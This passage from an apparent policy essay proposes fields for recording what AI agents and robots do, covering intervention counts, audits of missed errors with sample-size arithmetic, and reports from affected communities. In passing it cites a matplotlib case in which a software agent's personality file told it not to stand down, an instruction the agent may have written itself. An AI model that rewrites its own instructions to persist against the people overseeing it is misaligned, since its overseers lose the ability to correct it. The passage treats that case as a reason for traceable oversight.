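| How often they do | Requests, answers and unprompted interventions per mile or per task | The system's logs, using the regulator's definitions |
| With what result | What happened after each intervention, and errors that nobody caught | Independent auditors |
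| Who was affected | Injuries, near misses, blocked paths, complaints and unpaid help | Cities, schools, emergency services and field researchers |

The first field takes little extra work to record for software, because programmers already use tools that save every version of a file. In the matplotlib case, a version history would have shown when the instruction about not standing down was added to the software agent's personality file, and perhaps whether the owner or the agent wrote it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list the traceability of requirements and responsibilities among the lessons from past disasters that AI developers have yet to learn. The history can stay private as long as an investigator can get it after something goes wrong.

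Anthropic's usage data show that a company can collect much of the third field automatically, though Anthropic had trouble telling whether a person was involved at all. The fourth field is harder to collect because a missed error leaves no intervention to count. Auditors would have to check a random sample of runs in which nobody stepped in. If they check 300 and find no missed errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of these runs contains an error they would have recognised. To get below 1 in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000. That much checking may be worthwhile for a hospital's decisions about patients, but probably not for a hobbyist's software agent that sorts photographs.

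Companies are poorly placed to fill in the last field, since many of the people affected are not their customers. In Austin, the school district documented the violations by Waymo's cars. Other cities could give schools, road crews and fire departments a common form for such reports. But hardly anyone would report stepping aside for a delivery robot, so someone has to observe such small, frequent effects in person.
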